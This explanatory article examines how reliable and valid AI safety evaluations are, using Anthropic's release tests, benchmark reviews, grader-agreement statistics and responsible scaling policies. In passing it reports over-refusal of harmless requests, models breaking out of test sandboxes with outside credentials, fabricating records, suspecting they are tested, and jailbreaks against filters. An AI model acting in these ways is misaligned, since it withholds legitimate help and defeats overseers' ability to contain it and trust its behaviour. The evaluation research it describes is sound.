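# How reliable are the tests used to judge AI safety, and why do unreliable tests stay in use?

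## What is an AI safety evaluation, and what do reliable and valid mean?

An AI safety evaluation is a test that people use to judge how much harm an AI model could do, or is likely to do. The results help people decide whether to release a model and what restrictions to put on it. In September 2026, for example, the developer Anthropic released a language model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Before the release, Anthropic gave the model two long virology exercises, in which it had to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus from start to finish. The model scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, concluded that the model might have crossed a threshold labelled CB-1, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a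 basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released the public version with filters that block certain biology requests.

Anthropic considered the two scores together with other tests and expert ratings, and it had already treated earlier, weaker models as if they had crossed the line. Still, the margin between 0.81 and 0.80 is thin. Reliability concerns whether the model would score 0.81 again if someone repeated the exercise, and validity concerns whether that score means the model is dangerous.

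### The parts of an evaluation

A safety evaluation consists of tasks or prompts, a way of running the model on them, a scorer, a threshold and a conclusion. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to multi-step assignments that involve software tools. Running the model means choosing its version, the tools it may use and how long it may reason, and these choices can change the result a good deal. For example, several of Anthropic's biology scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that keeps declining to answer scores below its real ability.

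The scorer may be an answer key, a program, another AI model or a person. In one of Anthropic's exercises, specialists tried to plan an attack with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

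Evaluators judge a score by comparing it with a threshold, which can be a fixed number, such as 0.80, or a human result. For example, on a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

The conclusion is the step from the verdict to a claim about the world, and developers tend to explain it least. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for publishing results that often look strong while usually leaving out why those results indicate safety. In a November 2026 case, whether a model had met a threshold depended on that missing step. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress. The estimate for its next model, Mythos 5.2, was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed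 the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody can rule out 2 on those figures, so the company had to treat the threshold as met. (A day after the release, Anthropic did declare it met in a filing for investors, but because of what it expected from future models.) Both sides accepted the estimate but disagreed about who has to prove what when the confidence interval includes the threshold, which setting the threshold at 2 does not settle.

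Evaluations also differ in what they measure. Capability tests, such as the virology exercises, measure what a model can do. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the model could solve most of them only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold. Anthropic's staff and outside testers attacked the filters on Fable 5.1, and the company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a trick that defeats such protections).

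How testers treat a behaviour depends on the kind of test. Refusals interfere with a capability test, so testers remove them, but in a safeguard test refusals are the result testers want. Behaviour tests have a different problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than recent earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

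### Reliability

In the technical sense, a test is reliable to the extent that repeating it would give the same answer. *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010) points out that this is much narrower than the everyday sense, in which a reliable test is one that people can count on to be right. A current handbook chapter, *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), describes reliability as the consistency of scores over replications. With an AI model, a replication can mean running the model again (its answers vary from run to run), giving the same answers to another scorer, or changing details that ought not to matter. The chemistry experts who gave 3, 3 and 0 were rating scenarios they had worked out with the model themselves, so their disagreement may come from the scorers, the sessions or both.

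Anthropic recently changed a detail of its virology test by updating the software that runs the questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers these shifts too small to matter for the CB-1 question. That seems right, since all four scores are more than double the experts' average. But someone using the test to decide which model is better at virology would reach opposite conclusions depending on the version. A test needs to be more reliable when a decision depends on a finer distinction, and statisticians have methods for measuring reliability.

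### Validity

A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer measures how safely a model handles conversations about suicide by counting how often it declines to engage. A model that always declines will score 100% on every run and with any competent scorer. But a flat refusal gives a person in crisis no support and doesn't direct them to human help, so the top-scoring model may be one of the worst to talk to. Anthropic used this example in a November 2026 research post on the weaknesses of safety testing, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

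The same count of refusals would be fairly informative if the question were only whether the model ever gives out a method of suicide. So it makes little sense to ask whether the refusal test is valid without saying what its score is meant to show. Measurement specialists mostly agree that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, and that calling the test itself valid is a loose way of speaking.

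The idea comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of constructs, which are attributes, such as anxiety, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. They imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to defend that interpretation against others, such as that it measures academic ambition.

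Forty years later, Messick wrote more bluntly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what scores mean and extends to the actions people base on them. Three American associations have jointly published the profession's official guidance, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition likewise defines validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends including both interpretation and use, arguing that a test's adequacy always has to be judged for a specific purpose.

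Denny Borsboom and colleagues dissented from the majority view in 2004, arguing that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, however the scores are used. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies the psychologists' framework to AI, notes the disagreement and stays close to the majority. The majority's definition is probably more useful for release decisions, because disputes about those decisions are nearly always about a use of the scores. *Measurement to Meaning* gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is decent evidence that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version of the argument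 for policymakers, reduces it to comparing what someone claims with what they tested.

Tests of biological risk can also be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But it also found that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions, because the results made the danger plausible.

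### Content, construct and predictive validity

Older textbooks speak of several validities. Messick treats them as strands of evidence for a single judgement, but the separate names remain handy.

A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of the field that the conclusion covers. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. A model may be able to spot errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. The two skills may overlap, but evaluators would need evidence that they do.

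A test has construct validity when its score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure and little else. Messick says a test can fall short by leaving out important parts of the construct or by picking up something extraneous. Batalis illustrates the second problem with a question about the capital of Laos, which is much easier to answer when Vientiane is on a list with London, Paris and Rome. In AI testing, refusals can likewise lower a capability score, and evaluation awareness can inflate a behaviour score. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, met a related difficulty when they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they report no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research. A refusal is not sabotage,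 but it gives no evidence about what the model would have done had it accepted the task.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer tests how workers manipulate blocks only to predict something about their work on the job. A developer can check the predictive validity of a behaviour test by comparing its results with the model's conduct after release. For a test of whether a model helps with weapons, there are fortunately almost no real cases to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl thought construct validation was desirable for almost any test, but necessary in cases like this, where no outside measure is fully adequate and the argument for the test's validity has to rest on indirect evidence.

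### What a pass or a fail implies

Many evaluations end in a yes or no: the test flags the model or the model passes. Sensitivity, written *s* below, is the share of truly dangerous models that the test flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless models that it flags wrongly. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, because that chance also depends on the base rate, *b*, which is how common dangerous models are among those tested. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three:

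P(dangerous, given a flag) = *s* × *b* / [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

P(dangerous, given a pass) = (1 − *s*) × *b* / [(1 − *s*) × *b* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)]

Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (its false positive rate). If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a flagged model has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. If half of all models are dangerous, that chance rises to 90%, and a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

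When *s* and *f* are equal, the best estimate after the test is still the base rate. This happens when a test is saturated, meaning models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. If every model exceeds the threshold, dangerous or not, both rates are 100%. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could conduct influence campaigns, the score fell in the range that would suggest a dangerous level of skill. The company called the result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and its targets were simulated people.

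There is also a trade-off between the two rates, because a lower threshold flags more dangerous cases and more harmless ones. The same is true of filters. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A filter that blocked nothing would show an even larger drop, so the change is an improvement only if sensitivity held up, as Anthropic says it did. For dangerous capabilities, the inputs to Bayes' rule are mostly guesses. Nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure *s*.

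### Contested tests and entrenched tests

A test is contested when qualified people cite evidence to dispute its validity for its current use. Anthropic's chemical and biological testing is contested. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this judgement relies on exercises with perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic asked no third party to verify it. Outsiders often can't verify such judgements because much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A contested test may still give the right answer.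 Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden jump in ability, but he agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

A test is entrenched when an institution keeps using it to make decisions despite known flaws that would lead the same institution to reject it today under its own standard for new tests. The polygraph, or lie detector, is a familiar candidate.

A test that makes errors is merely imperfect, like every other test, if a well-informed institution would still choose it. A new test may have serious flaws that nobody has had time to find. People can also dislike a test for its cost or its results without having any evidence against it. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic concedes that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would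 work and accept some that would never produce a working virus. It still published the result for Mythos 5.1, but it gave the result little weight and said it intends to drop the test, so the test is flawed but not entrenched. If Anthropic had kept relying on the test for release decisions, whether the test was entrenched or merely imperfect would depend on whether anything better was available. An institution with no alternative might knowingly choose even a poor test, which would make the test merely imperfect.

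## How are reliability and validity checked, and how do AI tests fare?

Anthropic's virology score of 0.81 was just above its threshold of 0.80, but it was still unclear how much the score would change if someone repeated the exercise and how well it tracks the danger. Statisticians and psychologists developed most of the methods for answering such questions long before language models existed. The methods apply to AI with little change, but AI researchers use them unevenly.

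The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded each benchmark's definition of what it measured, choice of tasks, scoring method and justification for its conclusions. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. Its figures therefore describe general practice in the field, and the tests behind release decisions may be better or worse.

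### Standard errors and repeated runs

Suppose a test has *n* separate questions, each simply right or wrong, and a model answers a share *p* of them correctly. The standard error (SE) measures how much that share would typically vary with a fresh set of similar questions:

SE = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

An interval of about two standard errors either side of the score will contain the model's long-run average in roughly 95% of such tests. Anthropic's virology exercises are long assignments and don't have this form, but the formula gives a sense of scale. If a score of 0.81 came from 100 questions, the standard error would be 0.039 and the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.89. Testers would need about 5,900 questions to narrow it to 0.80–0.82. The sandbox result for Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more precise. Its 3.1% rate of reaching outside the sandbox comes from more than 1,800 scenarios,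 which gives an interval from about 2.3% to 3.9% if the scenarios count as independent. Chance can't explain the drop from the previous version's 21%.

Testers often put each question to a model several times to allow for variation between runs. With *K* runs per question, the formula becomes

SE² = (*V*q + *V*r / *K*) / *n*

where *V*q is the variance between questions (some are harder for the model than others) and *V*r is the variance between runs of the same question. Extra runs shrink only the second part. Take 100 questions on which a model scores 0.5. If the model has an even chance on every question, ten runs cut the standard error from 0.05 to 0.016. But if it always gets the same 50 right and the same 50 wrong, ten runs leave the standard error at 0.05, and anyone who describes the result as 1,000 trials is overstating the evidence.

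Testers can compare two models more precisely when both answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. They can take the difference between the models' scores on each question and compute the standard error of those differences, which is usually smaller than the one they would get by combining the models' separate standard errors.

These checks need only basic statistics, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety benchmarks seem little better. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. AIR 2024, which they consider one of the better ones, bases its list of risks on government regulations and company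 policies, but it reports a refusal rate of 89% without an uncertainty interval.

### What zero failures prove

The formula for the standard error breaks down when a model never fails, because it gives an error of zero. A different calculation is needed. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean record:

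*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower rates.

For a widely used model, a failure rate of 0.3% can mean many failures. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is the kind the test covered. A failure rate just under 0.3% would produce about 30 failures a day among those 10,000 requests. Limiting failures to one every hundred days would require a rate of one in a million, and testers would need three million trials without a failure to establish it.

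The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get. A thousand rewordings of twenty requests provide far less evidence than a thousand different requests. When testers write prompts that are nastier than ordinary traffic, as they often do, the everyday failure rate may be much lower than the test suggests. Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how common such requests are in real use. When they did this, systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in estimated risk.

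Developers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI "auditor" agents a large computing budget to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records for lost data. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs, because the auditor chose the conditions to produce it.

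### Rewording the questions

Small changes in wording can move a language model's scores a good deal, so it is worth asking the same question in several phrasings, which human exams rarely do. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave five models harmful requests in five forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. The researchers argue that a test with one standard wording for each request understates how much a model's safety depends on the form of the request.

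The average result over different wordings is a fair guide for ordinary users, but it understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying until one wording works. If each of ten wordings has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

In the review by Yu and colleagues, 89% of safety benchmarks used fixed datasets. A developer can run the same prompts on each new version and see whether a known problem has come back, which is how OpenAI uses its fixed tests. But a stable score on one set of wordings isn't evidence that the score would hold if the prompts were reworded.

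### Agreement between scorers

Most safety tests need someone, or something, to decide whether an answer was harmful. The obvious check is to have two scorers mark the same answers and count how often they agree. When harmful answers are rare, though, two scorers will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

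It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two scorers mark 100 answers, agree on 90, and each label 10 as harmful. The only way to arrange those numbers is this:

| | Scorer B: harmful | Scorer B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer A: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Scorer A: harmless** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If the scorers had marked independently at those rates, both would have said "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The scorers agreed on 90% of the answers overall, but of the ten that one scorer marked harmful, the other agreed on only five.

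A similar problem appears in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave as mental health counsellors. Two experts judged 100 sample dialogues, and an AI grader matched their verdicts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on between 64% and 80% of the dialogues. The paper calls the alignment between grader and experts strong, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the kappas as "fair".

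Kappa also depends on the share of answers marked harmful. If the scorers in the worked example had each marked 50 answers as harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from samples with very different shares of harmful answers are therefore not really comparable, and a low kappa may partly reflect an uneven split between harmful and harmless answers.

The reviewers of the 445 benchmarks also ran a version of this check on their own coding. Two of them independently coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, averaged 0.52 over 30 questions. That moderate agreement is a reason not to rely on the decimals in the review's percentages.

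### How far can AI graders be trusted?

Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one AI model grade another's answers. The evidence on whether this works is mixed, but it is less contradictory than it first appears.

The favourable results come from studies that checked AI graders against people on samples of their own data. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI graders and three people scored a balanced set of 80 examples. Kappa between graders and people was 0.71 for the models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, and the graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a Claude model as its grader, which reached a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on whether answers were unsafe. The Claude model agreed with GPT-4o, a grader from another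 company, on 95.2% of 250 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. The human comparison had only one annotator and deliberately included extra unsafe answers, which tends to raise kappa. The gap between 0.86 and 0.67 therefore probably doesn't mean that Claude agrees with people better than with GPT-4o.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence. Different graders also often reached different verdicts on the same answer.

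The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well graders judge answers from models under attack. Attacks that get past a model's protections can also distort its answers, producing text unlike anything the grader's designers checked it on. The researchers collected answers from many combinations of model and attack. People had judged half of these answers harmful and half harmless, and the graders performed close to chance. Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" did not fix the problem.

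These findings are consistent if a grader's accuracy depends on the kind of answer it is grading. A kappa of 0.74 on one study's outputs is good evidence of how the grader will perform on similar outputs, but weak evidence of how it will perform on garbled replies to a new attack. The grader therefore needs rechecking whenever the models, attacks or topics change, which uses some of the expert time that AI grading was supposed to save.

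Grading errors also don't necessarily cancel out when someone compares two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which a rule-based scorer and an AI grader disagreed about which of two Claude models an attack had broken more often. Graders can also overstate how often a rare behavior occurs. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will report that almost 6% are harmful.

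### Content coverage

A carefully scored test can still cover the wrong things, and checking for this starts with a definition of what the test is meant to measure. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. One of their examples is "harmlessness", which some alignment benchmarks aim to measure. People disagree about what harm is, so a contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, but readers need to know which definition a score is based on.

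The next step is to check whether the tasks are a fair sample of what the definition covers. The review found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they used whatever data was readily available. In its results section, the review reports that another 27.0% used convenience sampling in part, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. The review illustrates the danger with AIME, a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large, awkward numbers.

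Safety benchmarks have different gaps. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of anticipated risks, and only two to find entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model received a single isolated message. 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which don't distinguish trivial harms from grave ones. Only 36 graded severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the grades.

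Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are inadequate for claiming that a system is safe to deploy. That seems right for the benchmarks as a whole, but it is a weaker criticism of any single one. Nobody can draw a representative sample of unforeseen risks, and a narrow test of a known risk is useful if its designers explain how narrow it is. But only 34% of the benchmarks specified the risks they covered.

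### Correlation with other measures

Another check compares a test's scores with other measures. If a test measures honesty, models that do well on it should also do well on other honesty tests (convergent validity), and its scores should be less closely related to scores on, say, mathematics tests (discriminant validity). The best comparison is with an outside criterion, such as how often a model misleads users after release.

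Unreliable scores limit what any such comparison can show. The formula for this effect, attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Here reliability is a number from 0 to 1, which testers can estimate by giving a group of models the same test twice and correlating the results. If a safety test has a reliability of 0.6 and the record of incidents after release has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between them would be only about 0.55 even if what they measure were perfectly correlated. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.40 would imply a true correlation of about 0.73.

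So a weak correlation doesn't by itself show that a test is invalid, because noise may have weakened it. Anyone who blames noise has to measure it, but the necessary figures are often missing, since 84% of academic benchmarks report no uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same AI grader scores both tests, its mistakes can push both sets of scores in the same direction and make them look more closely related than they are.

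Checking scores against outside criteria is also difficult because developers hold back or retrain models that do badly. Most of the evidence from real use therefore comes from models with good scores, and correlations over a narrow range of scores tend to be low. Even so, OpenAI reports that models that did better on one of its tests tended to do better in production, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that techniques that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new, real-world tasks.

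### The "safetywashing" finding and later work

The best-known discriminant check on safety tests is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers combined the results of capability benchmarks into a single general score for each of dozens of models, then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. The researchers warned that developers could present gains in general capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

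The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has made the case for a single general ability less clear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the reviewers of the 445 benchmarks, analysed public scores on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. The average correlation between pairs of sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size would predict, so some of the apparent shared ability comes from bigger models doing better at most things. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden attributes that could explain many scores, found one dominant factor accounting for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for size.

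Kearns then built a model that includes size and allows for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. This model produced three factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability, but a version that allowed for levelling-off and left out size produced almost the same three factors, so the shape of the scale may explain most of the change. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

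The thesis contains no safety tests, so it doesn't measure how many safety scores still track capability. It shows that "general capability" in a study like *Safetywashing* may be a blend of several abilities and model size, and that the choice of statistical model affects how dominant general capability looks.

A correlation with capability doesn't prove safetywashing, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. The direction of the effect can help separate the two explanations. In Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, greater skill should make breaking out easier, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% over three versions of Claude is hard to attribute to skill at the task. The fall could still be partly due to the newer model's greater tendency to suspect that it is being tested.

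### Refusal rates and Anthropic's advice

Anthropic's research post *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) is the source of the earlier example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. It uses "safety eval" more narrowly than many people do, to mean tests of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, not tests of specific capabilities. Much of its advice matches the checks above, including having experts validate AI graders, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test. It also suggests pairing measurement specialists with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good answer would look like.

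Refusal rates are attractive because they are easy to count, and refusal is usually the right answer to a request with no legitimate purpose. For other requests, refusal rates mislead in at least two ways. One, as in the suicide example, is that they reward caution without penalising needless refusals. The share of harmful requests refused is a sensitivity, and it should be reported with a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests refused. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends measuring both. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, also counts over-refusal as a failure alongside harm. Outside testers are moving in the same direction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering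 harmless ones.

The other problem is that refusing isn't the same as avoiding harm. A model can answer a question about biology or computer security but withhold the operational details that would make the answer dangerous. Anthropic considers this better than a flat refusal in most such cases, but a test that counts refusals would mark it as a failure. Scorers can avoid the confusion by asking separately whether the model declined and whether it gave usable harmful content, as *Single Canonical Prompts* did. Refusals weren't easier to score consistently in that study, where the two AI graders had a kappa of 0.65 on refusal and 0.67 on harmful content.

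Anthropic also wants tests to use longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Longer and more realistic tests also carry risks, especially when testers turn off safeguards to see how a model behaves without them. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. This precaution is sensible, but it makes testing less like ordinary use for any model that will have internet access after release.

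## Which evaluations decide whether an AI model is released?

Very few releases depend on a single test score. In the United States and Europe, developers usually combine test results with other evidence in a written argument about risk, and their own executives decide whether the argument is good enough. The clearest exception is China, where the rules for public chatbots include numerical pass marks. The difference matters because an unreliable score does the most damage when it alone decides whether a model is released.

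### Anthropic's current rules

AI developers wrote the first rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability, for example in biology, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards.

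Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has thresholds, but crossing one has fewer automatic consequences. Two of the four are the chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. The third covers models with enough access and responsibility inside an organisation to carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

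For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones, which include filters, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic already had these protections when Mythos 5.1 scored just above the virology mark, so a score just below it would probably have changed little.

Anthropic's policy doesn't name the tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold. The company says it can't yet specify them in advance, and instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Its experts set out their case in a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board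 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both must approve a report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

Risk reports don't coincide with releases, so Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about the danger of sabotage, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports that claim with its behaviour tests, experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and an examination of how it trained the current models. An argument like this can still hold if one test fails, provided the other evidence doesn't share the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges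 that several parts of the argument might share one weakness, because evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic says it would also consider pausing in other cases. But both firm commitments depend on what competitors are doing, so no test result by itself requires the company to hold back a model.

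### Why Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026

Anthropic's tests once had a more mechanical role. The company's 2023 policy specified evaluations in advance, required a new round every three months, and called for a safety buffer so that the tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) includes a review of the policy's first year in its public log of changes. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company's methods also couldn't predict the size of the buffer with confidence.

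In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. The argument was getting harder to make by February 10, 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research. It said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff.

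Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave three reasons, and the first was about evaluation. Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it, and it said the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". In biology, its models did well on most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though the results weren't strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

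When results were unclear, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as it did in May 2025. But unclear results were much less useful for persuading governments and other companies to act, which had been one of the policy's aims.

Better tests would have resolved only the first reason, because the other two had little to do with testing. Anthropic said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest of its security levels for AI models "currently not possible".

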